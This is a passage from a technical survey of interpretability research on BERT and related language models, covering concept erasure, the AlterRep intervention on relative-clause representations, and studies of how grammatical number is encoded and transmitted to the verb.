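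Both papers tested their methods on last-layer [CLS] vectors from BERT without further training. They removed gender from the biographies, where the task was again occupation, and dialect from two collections of tweets. The task for one collection was sentiment, and for the other it was whether the tweet mentions another user. Simai and colleagues attacked their codes with a four-layer network, a Gaussian-kernel SVM and a nearest-neighbour classifier. The table gives the range over the three (in percent):

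| Dataset | Property, constant guess | Property, after removal | Task, constant guess | Task, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 53.7 | 54.3–56.8 | 30 | 73.3–75.4 |
| Tweets, mentions | 50.1 | 52.9–57.3 | 50 | 69.1–70.7 |
| Tweets, sentiment | 63.1 | 62.4–64.1 | 54.6 | 62.1–67.2 |

Before removal, classifiers predicted occupation with about 80.5 percent accuracy, so near-complete removal lowered accuracy by 5 to 7 points. At a similar level of leakage, Simai and colleagues measured only 56 percent accuracy for Obliviator and 61 percent for its supervised version. These comparisons use the best of five training runs for each method, so typical results may be somewhat worse.

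Earlier nonlinear methods left more information behind. On the same three datasets, Akbari and colleagues found that the best of them still allowed a classifier to beat guessing by 8 to 12 points. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) instead aligned the distributions of the groups' vectors, but on the biographies their method also gave a worse balance of leakage and accuracy than the method of Simai and colleagues.

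A probe that performs at chance is still weak evidence that the vectors are independent of the property. In one of Akbari and colleagues' tests, neural networks could not predict gender from the erased vectors, but a Gaussian-kernel SVM predicted it with about 80 percent accuracy. The networks nearly matched the SVM after the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, so the erased vectors still contained the information and the networks had failed to learn it.

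Simai and colleagues therefore also tested directly for dependence between code and dialect, on 20 separate samples from each collection of tweets. With 1,000 tweets per sample, the test never detected any. With 5,000, it detected dependence in 13 samples for the mention task and 10 for sentiment, where chance alone would produce about one. Some faint information about dialect therefore remains. In BERT's original vectors, the test found dependence every time.

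Part of the lost accuracy is unavoidable because gender correlates with occupation, so vectors that contain no information about gender cannot fully encode occupation. INLP also removes some information about correlated properties, and more thorough erasure removes more. For example, making a vector fully independent of part of speech would also remove much of its information about the word's identity.

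### What a new classifier can recover and what the frozen model uses

These studies mostly test whether a newly trained classifier could recover the property. That is the right test for a company that wants to keep gender out of a hiring system, because someone may train another classifier on the same vectors. Causal probing tests whether BERT, with its weights unchanged, still uses the property after the intervention, so the two tests can give different results.

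An experiment by Simai and colleagues on Llama-2-7B, a left-to-right model, shows that an edit can mostly reverse a property's effect on the output layer while making the original property easier for a new classifier to recover. They altered the model's last vector for each biography to indicate the other gender. After activation addition, which adds a fixed vector, the frozen output layer scored words of the new gender higher in 92.6 percent of cases. Yet a new classifier recovered the original gender with 99.3 percent accuracy, up from 78.1 percent before the change. Presumably the method had pushed men's and women's vectors in opposite directions, so the direction of the push revealed the original gender.

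They also altered BERT's vectors, but the frozen component in that experiment was a gender classifier trained on the original vectors. Shifting the vectors of women's biographies by the difference between the class averages caused the classifier to label 99.97 percent of them male. This is little evidence about BERT's own layers, which may read gender differently.

If a vector is statistically independent of number, no later layer can obtain number from that vector. But even if a nonlinear probe can recover number, BERT's later layers may not, because their weights are fixed and may not respond to the remaining traces. So if linear removal in a middle layer leaves BERT's choice of verb unchanged, a successful nonlinear probe does not show whether BERT used those traces or chose the verb without them.

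The new erasers cannot yet be used as they are to settle this, because BERT's layers take 768 numbers in their usual arrangement. Obliviator produces a new set of features, and the code of Simai and colleagues has 512 numbers. Their decoder returns vectors of the original size, and giving it the same label for every text would avoid putting the property back. When they did this with the biographies, a new classifier still predicted occupation from the decoded vectors with 80.0 percent accuracy, well above the 73 to 75 percent measured on the strongly erased codes. A decoder cannot add information about occupation, so the encoder in this test had probably removed less of the gender information. Neither paper passed the erased vectors through BERT's remaining layers or its word-prediction layer.

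## Setting a property to its opposite value: relative clauses

The experiments so far removed a property and measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words. In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021), Ravfogel, Prasad, Linzen and Goldberg instead set a property to a chosen value and tested whether BERT's predictions changed as English grammar implies they should. Their method, AlterRep, uses the directions that INLP finds, but reverses or enlarges a vector's components along those directions instead of deleting the components. They used it to test whether BERT relies on the boundaries of relative clauses when predicting "is" or "are".

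### How AlterRep changes a vector

Suppose INLP has trained m linear probes for a property with two values, and let w₁, …, w_m be their directions, each scaled to length 1. The directions are at right angles to one another, so any representation h splits into a part in the nullspace, h_N, and one component along each direction:

h = h_N + Σᵢ (wᵢᵀh) wᵢ

INLP keeps only h_N. AlterRep also keeps h_N, but adds the components back with whichever sign the researcher wants:

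h⁺ = h_N + α Σᵢ |wᵢᵀh| wᵢ

h⁻ = h_N − α Σᵢ |wᵢᵀh| wᵢ

Every component lies on the positive side of its probe's boundary in the positive counterfactual, h⁺, and on the negative side in the negative counterfactual, h⁻. Components already on the wanted side keep their sign, and the others flip. α sets the strength of the change. When α is 1, a flipped component becomes its mirror image, and setting α to 0 would give plain INLP.

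The probes' answers follow from the algebra. The nullspace part scores zero on every probe, and a component along one direction scores zero on all the other probes, which leaves

wⱼᵀh⁻ = −α |wⱼᵀh|

This is negative unless the original score was exactly zero, so every INLP probe assigns h⁻ to the negative class. The proof assumes probes without a constant b. It covers only the probes, so how BERT's later layers respond to the new vector must be tested experimentally.

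The earlier example had a probe with θ = (0.6, 0.8) and the vector h = (2, 1), which scored 2. Its component along θ was (1.2, 1.6), and the rest was (0.8, −0.6). Reversing the component gives the mirror image:

(0.8, −0.6) − (1.2, 1.6) = (−0.4, −2.2)

The mirror image scores −2. With α = 4, the value that Ravfogel and colleagues used in their main experiments, the two counterfactuals are

h⁻ = (0.8, −0.6) − 4 × (1.2, 1.6) = (−4, −7)

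h⁺ = (0.8, −0.6) + 4 × (1.2, 1.6) = (5.6, 5.8)

and they score −8 and 8. The negative counterfactual lies 10 units from the original vector and the positive one only 6, because flipping a component moves the vector further than enlarging it does. AlterRep therefore disturbs a vector more when it contradicts what the vector already encodes.

### What grammar predicts

A relative clause modifies a noun, as "the officers love" modifies "skater" in "The skater the officers love [MASK] happy". The masked verb belongs to the main clause, so it must agree with "skater", and the correct form is "is". "Officers", the subject of "love", is a distractor. A model that wrongly treated the masked verb as part of the relative clause should make it agree with "officers" and choose "are".

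The property Z is therefore whether a word is inside a relative clause, with "inside" as the positive value. Ravfogel and colleagues derived three predictions for a model that follows English grammar:

1. When the subject and the noun in the relative clause differ in number, marking the masked verb as inside the clause should make the wrong form more likely, and marking it as outside should make the wrong form less likely.
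2. Other sentences should not change. In "The officers that love the skaters [MASK] nice", both nouns are plural, so the verb is "are" either way. "The officer [MASK] nice" has no relative clause.
3. If BERT represents relative clauses as one abstract category, directions learned from one type of relative clause should have the same effects in sentences with another type.

Subject-verb agreement across a relative clause is hard for some models. Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, found that an LSTM was right only 50 percent of the time on sentences like "The farmer that the parents love swims", while people were right 85 percent of the time. When the subject was plural and the noun in the clause was singular, the LSTM's accuracy fell to 18 percent, partly because it was biased towards singular verbs. Goldberg found that BERT-base does much better,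 with an accuracy of 84 to 89 percent across relative clauses, depending on the type of clause.

### The experiment

To find the directions, Ravfogel and colleagues needed words inside and outside relative clauses. They generated sentences from templates by Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen (2019), in *Using Priming to Uncover the Organization of Syntactic Representations*, which cover five types of clause:

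| Type of relative clause | Example |
|---|---|
| Object | The conspiracy that the employee welcomed divided the country. |
| Reduced object | The conspiracy the employee welcomed divided the country. |
| Passive | The conspiracy that was welcomed by the employee divided the country. |
| Reduced passive | The conspiracy welcomed by the employee divided the country. |
| Subject | The employee that welcomed the conspiracy searched the buildings. |

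Two further sets contained similar sentences without relative clauses, such as "The employee welcomed the conspiracy and searched the buildings". These sets kept the probes from relying on particular words. "Book" is inside a relative clause in "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" but not in "My cousin liked the book and hated movies", so a probe has to use the context. Each set had 4,800 sentences.

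All the training verbs were in the past tense, which in English usually has the same form for singular and plural. Ravfogel and colleagues did not want the directions to encode agreement, because an intervention that altered number directly could change the verb for reasons unrelated to clause boundaries. The precaution is imperfect for passive clauses with "that", since "was" and "were" differ in number.

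INLP then found eight directions for each type of clause. For the test, Ravfogel and colleagues used Marvin and Linzen's sentences with "is" or "are" as the main verb and added matching sentences with passive clauses, for a total of 1,750 per construction. They masked the verb, altered only the vector at [MASK], in one layer at a time, and let the remaining layers run. They measured the probability of error:

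P(error) = p(wrong form) / (p(wrong form) + p(right form))

If BERT gives "is" a probability of 0.6 and "are" 0.2, and "is" is right, the probability of error is 0.2 / 0.8, or 25 percent. This measure can detect a shift too small to change which form BERT prefers. The control used the same procedure with ten random sets of directions. The experiments covered six sizes of BERT, from a version with two layers and 128 numbers per vector to BERT-large.

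### Results in BERT-base

In sentences whose two nouns differed in number, the predicted effects appeared when Ravfogel and colleagues altered a layer between the fifth and the eighth. The effect of marking the verb as inside the relative clause was largest at layer 7, where it raised the probability of error by 14 percentage points, from about 8 percent to about 22 percent. BERT must still have preferred the right form in most sentences.

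Marking the verb as outside the clause lowered the error only at layers 5 and 6. The largest decrease was 2 points, at layer 6, and the error bars before and after overlapped. Ravfogel and colleagues attribute the small effect to BERT having little room to improve, since it had already preferred the right form in 95 percent of the sentences and presumably already encoded the verb as outside the clause. They therefore examined the sentences BERT had got wrong. In these, the probability of error fell by up to 16 points, again at layer 6, and BERT switched to preferring the right form in up to 30 percent of cases.

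The second prediction held. Error probabilities did not change significantly in sentences without a relative clause or in those where both nouns had the same number. Random directions caused very small changes in some cases, which did not match any of the predictions.

The results were mostly similar with other numbers of directions and other values of α. Errors also increased in the control sentences when α was 8 and, to a lesser degree, when it was 6. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that such large changes may move the vector too far from those that BERT normally produces. With 32 or 64 directions, the results for the control sentences changed when they intervened on the initial word vectors, before the first layer. They do not explain this effect.

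Results were similar in the other models, except the smallest. In BERT-large, altering layers 12 to 17 of 24 produced the predicted changes. Three of the smaller models had one or two layers, near the middle or in the second half, where the changes matched the first prediction and were larger than those from random directions. At these layers, marking the verb as inside the clause raised errors, but marking it as outside did not. The smallest model, which has two layers, had no such layer. Random directions also had larger effects in the smaller models, perhaps because eight directions are a larger share of a shorter vector.

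### Do different relative clauses share a representation?

Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on the others, though less strongly. For example, directions from subject clauses could affect agreement across object clauses. Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that BERT's representation of clause boundaries is partly shared across clause types and partly specific to each.

Earlier work had found some evidence that LSTMs share information across types of relative clause. Prasad and colleagues trained LSTMs a little further on 20 sentences with one type of relative clause. Sentences with other types then became more predictable to the models, and the gain was larger than for sentences with nearly the same words but no relative clause. That experiment could not locate the shared information because it only compared predictions before and after the extra training, whereas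 AlterRep ties such information to particular directions in particular layers of BERT.

The shared part may not be specific to relative clauses. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) traced the internal features that language models use for agreement and found that over 85 percent of the features used across a relative clause were also used across a prepositional phrase, as in "the boy with the keys". Many of these features detected the start of either kind of phrase. The AlterRep study's examples of sentences without relative clauses are simple sentences and sentences like "The bankers knew the officer [MASK] nice", where no phrase separates the verb from its subject. BERT's directions could therefore encode whether a word belongs to any phrase that modifies the subject, not specifically a relative clause.

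A more recent study found a similar result for the number information itself. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) used prepositional phrases alone to isolate 18 neurons and one attention head that carry the subject's number to the verb in Pythia-1B, a left-to-right model. Replacing these components' activity with that from a sentence whose subject had the opposite number produced 83 percent of the effect of changing the subject itself. The figure was 89 percent across subject relative clauses and 80 percent across object relative clauses.

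Relative clauses also share some structure with questions and other constructions in which a phrase appears away from its usual position. In "I wonder what the lion ate", "what" is the object of "ate" but comes before it, leaving a gap after the verb. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) studied seven such constructions in Pythia models. They copied a vector's component along one direction from a sentence with a gap into a sentence without one, and trained the direction so that this made the model predict a gap. Directions trained on some constructions worked far better on other constructions than on two control tasks, one of which was subject–verb agreement.

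In that study, directions learned from relative clauses transferred little to other constructions, even though relative clauses were the most frequent of the seven constructions and frequent ones tended to transfer well. Boguraev and colleagues attribute this to linguistic differences, such as relative clauses being part of a noun phrase. Their experiment concerned gaps rather than clause boundaries, so it doesn't directly test the categories that AlterRep found in BERT.

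### Why the direction of a change matters

A removal experiment tests only whether the model does worse, and the comparison of INLP with LEACE showed that unnecessary deletions can cause much of that decline. AlterRep's predictions are less likely to come true by accident. The same eight directions must increase errors when the components have one sign and reduce them when they have the other, and only in sentences where the two readings call for different verbs. If the intervention had only blurred the subject's number, errors should also have increased in sentences with two plural nouns. If it had deleted something generally useful, neither sign should have improved the predictions.

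Each part of the result is weaker evidence on its own. BERT began with an error probability of 8 percent, so any disturbance that pushed its choice towards even odds would have increased errors. If BERT already encodes the verb as outside the clause, marking it as inside is also the larger disturbance, because the components have to flip. Random damage could also have produced the 16-point decrease, which was in sentences BERT had got wrong, where the error probability started above 50 percent. The small decrease over all sentences does not have this problem, but it is within the error bars.

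*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) presents the results as confirming that clause boundaries have a causal effect on BERT's choice of verb. The evidence for this is strongest at layers 5 and 6, where the two counterfactuals moved the predictions in opposite directions. At layer 7, where errors increased most, the evidence depends on there being no change in the control sentences or with random directions.

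It is less clear that BERT treated the altered verb as if it were inside the clause. Hao and Linzen (2023) point out in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* that erasing number should lower accuracy to about 50 percent, while reversing it should lower accuracy to nearly 0. The average error probability of 22 percent is well below what a reversal should produce.

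Hao and Linzen achieved a reversal by changing BERT's representation of the subject's grammatical number. Using sentences from the AlterRep study, they flipped components along eight INLP directions for number, with a strength equivalent to α = 4. Doing this to every word's vector in layer 8 reduced BERT's accuracy from 91.7 percent to 15.4 percent. They put the largest effect in the AlterRep study at no more than 35 points, and take this to suggest that linear directions encode only a small part of what BERT represents about clause boundaries.

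The two experiments differ in ways that could also explain the gap. Number directly determines the verb's form, while a clause boundary matters only because it indicates which noun is the subject. If the vector at [MASK] already encodes the subject's number, changing the boundary may have little effect. Ravfogel and colleagues also altered only the vector at [MASK], so the other words' vectors still encoded the sentence's original structure, which later layers could use.

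### Why the absence of an effect is weak evidence

Linear probes detected whether a word was inside a relative clause with over 90 percent accuracy at every layer of BERT-base, yet the intervention had the predicted effects only between layers 5 and 8. Ravfogel and colleagues take this as further evidence that probes can detect properties that the model does not use. The result is good evidence that probe accuracy cannot identify the layers where an intervention will work, but it does not show that BERT ignores clause boundaries in the other layers.

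If the property is changed in an early layer, BERT may restore the original value from the other words before using it, as it seems to do with part of speech in unmasked text. By the late layers, BERT may have already determined the verb's number. There is no more attention after the last layer, so a change there could not make the model use the number of a different noun, even if it relied heavily on clause boundaries.

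The intervention may also have missed the encoding that BERT uses. Ravfogel and colleagues caution that AlterRep relies on linear probes while BERT's layers are nonlinear, so negative results should be interpreted more cautiously than positive ones. For grammatical number, Canby and colleagues later found AlterRep less reliable than nonlinear methods in the first nine layers.

Hao and Linzen show that a null result can be misleading. Flipping number in layers 10 to 12 had no effect on BERT's choice of verb when they learned the directions from the vectors of subjects. But accuracy fell to 7.6 percent when they learned the directions from the position of the verb and intervened there at layer 12. BERT was using a linear encoding of number that the first directions had failed to capture. The same could have happened with relative clauses, because Ravfogel and colleagues learned their directions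 from words such as "book" and "cousin" and applied them to [MASK].

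## Finding the encoding the model uses: grammatical number

A probe can read grammatical number from the subject's vector in BERT's last layer, but reversing the number there does not change the verb BERT predicts. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* calls such an encoding spurious and calls one that the model uses functional. To tell them apart, Lasri and colleagues delete a candidate encoding and check whether BERT then fails at a task that requires number. The test works only if the task really does require number, the deletion harms nothing else, and the vectors hold no second copy of the information.

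### Does success on the task prove that BERT uses number?

Lasri and colleagues conclude from BERT's high agreement scores on Wikipedia sentences that it uses number, reasoning that a model must use number to do the task. But BERT could also have learned which words tend to occur near which verb forms, which could let it choose between "goes" and "go" without working out whether the subject is singular.

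Some evidence for this comes from *Does BERT really agree?*, which Lasri and two of the same colleagues published the same year. They replaced one word at a time in Wikipedia sentences with another of the same category and number. These swaps leave the grammar unchanged, but in sentences with a distractor, replacing a word close to the masked verb could lower accuracy considerably, even if that word belonged to a different clause. Replacing the subject had little effect. BERT also often did better on Wikipedia sentences, which come from its training text, than on meaningful sentences that researchers had constructed. The usage study also took its test sentences from Wikipedia.

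Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021) similarly found, in *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, that standard agreement tests overestimate how consistently models conjugate arbitrary verbs. Models scored up to 40 percent better on verbs to which they assigned high probability in the context.

BERT could use number without getting it from the subject. *Does BERT agree?* points out that masking one word of an agreeing pair leaves other cues in place, such as the determiner. "These" before a noun shows that the noun is plural, and a verb in a relative clause can too. Success on the task therefore shows only that something correlated with number reaches the masked position. The intervention tests whether BERT has a general encoding of number and which word's vector it reads number from.

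### V-information

Lasri and colleagues first measured how much information about number a linear probe could extract at each layer. They used V-information, which Xu, Zhao and colleagues introduced in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). V-information is the amount by which access to the vector lowers the best loss that a family of classifiers, here the linear probes, can reach. Ravfogel and colleagues used the same quantity to define ε-guardedness. For example, 32 percent of the subjects in Linzen and colleagues' Wikipedia sentences are plural, so the best constant guess has a loss of about 0.90 bits. If a linear probe with access to the vector reduces the loss to 0.09 bits, the V-information is 0.81 bits, or 90 percent of the original uncertainty.

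Mutual information is a more familiar measure than V-information, but it doesn't account for how hard the information is to extract. V-information can never exceed mutual information, so a high value guarantees that the vector contains the property.

A low value guarantees much less. Lasri and colleagues argue that a model can use a property only if a probe can extract it. They cite the data processing inequality, a theorem that no computation on a vector can increase its mutual information with a property. But Xu and colleagues show that V-information violates this inequality. In the XOR arrangement, for example, a linear probe extracts 0 bits about number. A layer that multiplies the two coordinates raises this to 1 bit without using information from any other word. *Conditional probing* (2021) describes this as constructing V-information by computation. So if a linear probe failed in a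 middle layer, BERT's later layers might still be able to use number from that layer. This problem hardly affects the results for nouns, because the probes extracted nearly all the available information about their number.

### Different encodings for nouns and verbs

Lasri and colleagues trained separate probes on BERT-base-uncased for subject nouns, verbs, the [MASK] tokens that replaced verbs, and a mix of nouns and verbs. For nouns and visible verbs, V-information was close to its maximum at every layer, as expected, since "boy" and "boys" are different tokens. For masked verbs, it was zero in the initial word vectors, where every [MASK] is the same, and rose to nearly its maximum in the middle layers.

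Lasri and colleagues then compared the directions of the probes. In the first six layers, the noun and verb probes pointed in roughly opposite directions, and in later layers they were mostly at right angles. In the lower layers, a probe trained on verbs systematically got the number of nouns wrong. They suggest that this is because some tokens, such as "hit", can be either a singular noun or a plural verb. From layer 6 on, the probes for visible and masked verbs were closely aligned.

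These angles describe only the probes, so Lasri and colleagues intervened on BERT's representations. They used INLP to learn a projection for each kind of word and applied it to the vector of either the subject or [MASK]. Deleting the noun directions from the subject's vector damaged BERT's agreement, but deleting the verb or masked-verb directions did not. At [MASK], deleting the masked-verb directions damaged agreement, but deleting the noun directions did not. BERT therefore uses different parts of the vector for number in nouns and in verbs.

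A single linear probe trained on the mixed set of nouns and verbs was accurate but missed the encoding BERT uses. It classified both nouns and verbs perfectly, and masked verbs as well, but deleting the mixed-set directions at [MASK] had little effect on BERT's choice of verb. This is slightly puzzling, because the mixed set includes visible verbs, and probes for visible verbs resemble those for masked verbs in the upper layers.

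Swapping the projections is also a stricter control than deleting random directions. The dozens of noun directions encode information that BERT uses at the noun, but deleting them at [MASK] did no damage. The damage from the matching projection is therefore unlikely to come from the number of deletions alone.

INLP still probably deleted more than number. It removed up to 70 directions from noun representations, where LEACE would need only one for a property with two values. In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) explain why a method that stops only when number becomes unpredictable can delete too much. They imagine a language model that produces only two verb forms, "goes" 70 percent of the time and "walk" 30 percent. Suppose that one axis of its vectors encodes number and another encodes which verb it is. Deleting the number axis is the right intervention,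 but number can still be predicted perfectly from the other axis, because "go" is always singular in this model and "walk" is always plural. All 0.88 bits of information about number remain, and removing them requires deleting the verb's identity too.

Guerner and colleagues avoid this by pairing the number part of one vector with the rest of another, chosen independently, so that number can no longer be inferred from correlated features. They also measure information using the language model's own output probabilities, because V-information depends on an outside classifier. By their measure, a single direction found with LEACE contained a large share of the information about verb number in left-to-right models. BERT may need only a few of the directions that Lasri and colleagues deleted, and the deletion experiments do not show which.

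### Which word's number matters at each layer

Lasri and colleagues deleted number from one layer at a time and let the remaining layers run. The table shows how many directions they removed and how many percentage points of agreement accuracy BERT lost:

| Layer | Directions deleted at the noun | Accuracy lost | Directions deleted at [MASK] | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 17 | 32 | 1 | 4 |
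| 1 | 51 | 32 | 13 | 1 |
| 2 | 33 | 27 | 15 | 1 |
| 3 | 70 | 29 | 26 | 1 |
| 4 | 22 | 28 | 30 | 1 |
| 5 | 37 | 29 | 17 | 0 |
| 6 | 48 | 22 | 21 | 1 |
| 7 | 52 | 9 | 44 | 0 |
| 8 | 64 | 4 | 24 | 0 |
| 9 | 39 | 0 | 22 | 9 |
| 10 | 22 | 0 | 22 | 29 |
| 11 | 39 | 0 | 26 | 33 |
| 12 | 26 | 0 | 33 | 23 |

Deleting the same number of random directions led to a loss of at most 1 point, except in the initial word vectors (layer 0), where the loss was 6 points at the noun and 3 at [MASK]. The 4 points lost from deleting grammatical number at [MASK] in layer 0 are therefore probably due to general damage, since that vector contains no information about grammatical number.

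A loss of around 30 points is about what one would expect if BERT lost all information about number. Goldberg measured about 97 percent accuracy on sentences of this kind, and always choosing the singular would give about 68 percent. So up to layer 5, deleting number from the noun leaves BERT no more accurate than always choosing the singular. From layer 10, the noun no longer matters, and most of BERT's advantage over that baseline depends on [MASK].

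Between these layers, neither vector is essential. At layer 8, deleting number from the noun lowers performance by 4 points and deleting it from [MASK] does not lower it at all, although a probe can already read number from [MASK] by then. Later layers evidently restore it from other words. Lasri and colleagues conclude that number moves from the noun to the verb between layers 3 and 8, but they cannot say exactly where. The losses at the noun suggest that layers 6 to 8 matter most, since the number information that had left the noun before then was not enough for BERT to choose the right verb.

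### Number travels through other words

Only attention can move information from one word's vector to another's, so Lasri and colleagues also cut attention to the subject. In one version, they set the attention weight from [MASK] to the subject to zero in all 12 heads of a layer. In the other, they did this for every token, so that no word could receive information from the subject. They applied each cut to every range of consecutive layers.

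Cutting attention in a single layer had almost no effect in either version. Cutting the direct link between [MASK] and the noun lowered accuracy by about 10 points at most, and cutting it in layers 6 to 10 was enough for nearly the full effect. Preventing every token from attending to the noun lowered accuracy by up to about 40 points, with the largest effect for layers 2 to 8. The difference means that much of the number information reaches [MASK] indirectly, through other words that attend to the noun.

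*Spying on your neighbors* (2020) reports that probes could read the subject's number well from BERT's representation of every token in a sentence, while the subject's gender was only about 75 percent recoverable from the other words. The probes could not show that BERT uses the copies of the subject's number in other words, but the attention cuts suggest that it does.

The cuts are less specific than the projections because they hide everything about the noun, including its meaning. This may be why BERT lost 40 points, more than it would lose by always choosing the singular. With the subject hidden, BERT may also have made the verb agree with a distractor. The loss from cuts in several layers was larger when the subject and verb were close, which Lasri and colleagues relate to the many attention heads that focus on neighbouring words.

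Li, Wisniewski and Crabbé (2022), in *How Distributed are Distributed Representations?*, found an even clearer detour in a French left-to-right model. In "les amis que j'ai rencontrés" ("the friends that I met"), the participle "rencontrés" is plural because "amis" is. The word "que" has the same form in the singular and the plural, so it can carry number only if the model has copied it there. Li and colleagues hid words from the participle only and measured how often the model still chose the right form (in percent):

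| Hidden from the participle | All sentences | Sentences with two distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.6 | 71.4 |
| The noun | 84.0 | 47.0 |
| "Que" | 79.0 | 36.4 |
| The noun and "que" | 76.6 | 27.2 |
| Words between the noun and the participle, except "que" and the auxiliary | 85.3 | 68.3 |

Hiding "que" lowered accuracy more than hiding the noun did. When both words were hidden in sentences with two distractors, the model was wrong almost three times out of four, so it must have been following the distractors. The last row shows a control that the BERT experiment lacks, in which the other words were hidden instead. This lowered accuracy only slightly in the hardest sentences, so the larger losses there do not come simply from having fewer words to attend to.

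In the French model, number was concentrated in the words between the noun and the participle. Probes predicted it with 94 percent accuracy from those words but only 72 percent from later words, compared with 65 percent for always guessing the singular. This differs from the even spread in BERT, perhaps because a left-to-right model no longer needs the number once it has produced the participle.

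### Reversing the subject's number

Hao and Linzen reversed number instead of deleting it. They learned their INLP directions b_j from 4,000 vectors of singular and plural subjects and changed a vector h as follows:

h̃ = h − α Σⱼ λⱼbⱼ, where λⱼ = bⱼᵀh

Setting α to 1 deletes the components along these directions, and setting it to 2 reverses them without changing their length. The largest effects came with α = 5, which reverses each component and makes it four times as long. AlterRep pushes every component to a side the researcher chooses, whereas this formula reverses each component's existing sign.

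When Hao and Linzen changed only the subject's vector at layer 8, accuracy fell just to 57.5 percent, compared with 15.4 percent when they changed every word's. This average hides a sharp difference between two kinds of sentence:

- In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", only "author" shows that the subject is singular. Changing its vector in any layer from 0 to 6 brought accuracy close to zero.
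- In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the verb "admires" also agrees with "author". Changing the vector of "author" had no effect, and neither did changing "author" and "admires" together.

Hao and Linzen conclude that a second cue makes BERT spread the number over more positions. The swapped projections of Lasri and colleagues suggest another possible explanation. Hao and Linzen learned their directions from nouns, and BERT encodes the number of verbs differently, so the intervention may have left "admires" singular. Repeating the intervention with directions learned from verbs would test this.

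Two further experiments support the main result. Hao and Linzen obtained similar results with 25 other BERT-base models, each trained from a different random starting point. They also applied the intervention to words other than nouns and verbs and tested how well BERT could still predict them. Changing these words along the number directions did not worsen its predictions, while changing them along eight random directions multiplied its perplexity, a measure of uncertainty, by 52.8 on average. The second experiment rules out broad damage to the sentence, but the intervention could still remove other information from the nouns and verbs.

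### Where the two studies agree and differ

Both studies find that BERT uses a linear encoding of number in choosing the verb, that it depends on the noun's vector in the lower layers and on the masked position in the highest ones, and that several positions hold the information in between. Their results at layer 8 are consistent with each other, since Lasri and colleagues found that deleting number from either the noun or [MASK] had almost no effect, and Hao and Linzen had to change all the vectors to reverse BERT's choice. Hao and Linzen also found that directions from the verb's position work at layer 12 but subject directions do not, which matches the separate encodings for nouns and verbs.

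The reversal is the stronger evidence that the model uses the encoding, since accidental damage would be unlikely to make BERT choose the wrong form in 85 percent of sentences. But Hao and Linzen tested only "is" and "are" in sentences built from templates, while Lasri and colleagues used many verbs in natural text.

Hao and Linzen also conclude, more boldly, that the linear encoding fully determines how BERT conjugates verbs. This may be true of their sentences, although BERT still got 15 percent of them right at layer 8. They acknowledge that word associations or the wider context might matter in more natural text, and the word-replacement experiments suggest that word associations do matter. Lasri and colleagues claim only that BERT relies on a linear encoding.

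The two studies also explain the spread of number differently. Hao and Linzen attribute it to words, such as "admires", that show the subject's number on their own. Lasri and colleagues cut attention to the noun and found that words also pick up number from it. Both can happen in the same sentence, but the large loss when BERT cannot attend to the noun suggests that the noun is the main source in ordinary text.

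### Newer evidence from individual features

A direction may play no part in the model's normal choice of verb even if manipulating it changes the verb. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, found such a case in Pythia-70M, a small left-to-right model. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a vector into a short list of active features. Setting one feature to a high value just before the verb strongly promoted plural verbs. But in unaltered sentences with a relative clause, the feature matched the number of the noun inside the clause rather than the subject's, so the model could not have been using it to make the main verb agree.

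This objection applies less to the BERT experiments, because deleting or reversing a component changes only what the vector already contains. It is still a reason to check how a direction behaves in unaltered sentences before calling an encoding functional.

Solinsky and Pakhomov also found separate features for "plural noun" and "generate a plural verb", much like BERT's separate encodings. In Pythia-70M and two larger models, the plural features affected the verb more than the corresponding singular features did. They infer that the models mark plural nouns and treat the singular as the absence of that mark. Hao and Linzen's formula treats singular and plural symmetrically. If BERT also marks mainly the plural, reversing the components of a plural subject should work better than reversing those of a singular one. Averaging accuracy over both would hide this difference.

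## Gradient-based interventions and the measurement of linguistic competence

AlterRep and the reversal method of Hao and Linzen both need linear probes. This limits them if BERT encodes a property nonlinearly, and neither method applies directly to something as complex as the structure of a whole sentence. Gradient-based interventions work with any differentiable probe, meaning one where a researcher can calculate how a small change to the vector would affect the prediction. The researcher trains the probe, freezes it, and moves the vector until the probe predicts the wanted value.

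### Following a probe's gradient

Let L(g(h), z) be the loss that measures how badly the prediction of a probe g fits the label z. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the probe's weights. A gradient-based intervention keeps the weights fixed, sets the label to the wanted value z′, and lowers the loss by adjusting h:

h ← h − η ∇_h L(g(h), z′)

The gradient ∇_h L points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so subtracting it lowers the loss. The number η sets the step size.

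With a linear probe for two values, the gradient always lies along the probe's direction θ, as in AlterRep. With a nonlinear probe, the gradient depends on h. In the XOR arrangement, a probe can use the product x₁x₂ as its score, which is positive for singular words and negative for plural ones. The gradient of this score is (x₂, x₁). Lowering the score of the singular point (2, 1) with a step of size 1 gives (2, 1) − (1, 2) = (1, −1), which is plural. The same rule moves the singular point (−2, −1) in the opposite direction, to (−1, 1), which is also plural.

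Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, had already tried this on an LSTM. They paused the network after the subject of a sentence, used their probes to move its internal vectors slightly towards the correct grammatical number, and let it continue. Its accuracy on agreement rose from 78.1 to 85.4 percent on ordinary sentences and from 70.7 to 75.6 percent on nonsense sentences with the same grammar. The first gain is only three of 41 sentences, so the second, about 18 of 369, is better evidence that the LSTM used the information the probes had found.

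### Changing the parse of an ambiguous sentence

Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, applied the idea to sentence structure in BERT, using parse trees, which link each word to the word it depends on. They used two existing kinds of linear probe. The depth probe predicts how far each word is from the root of the tree, and the distance probe predicts how many links separate each pair of words. They also built nonlinear distance probes with two and three layers.

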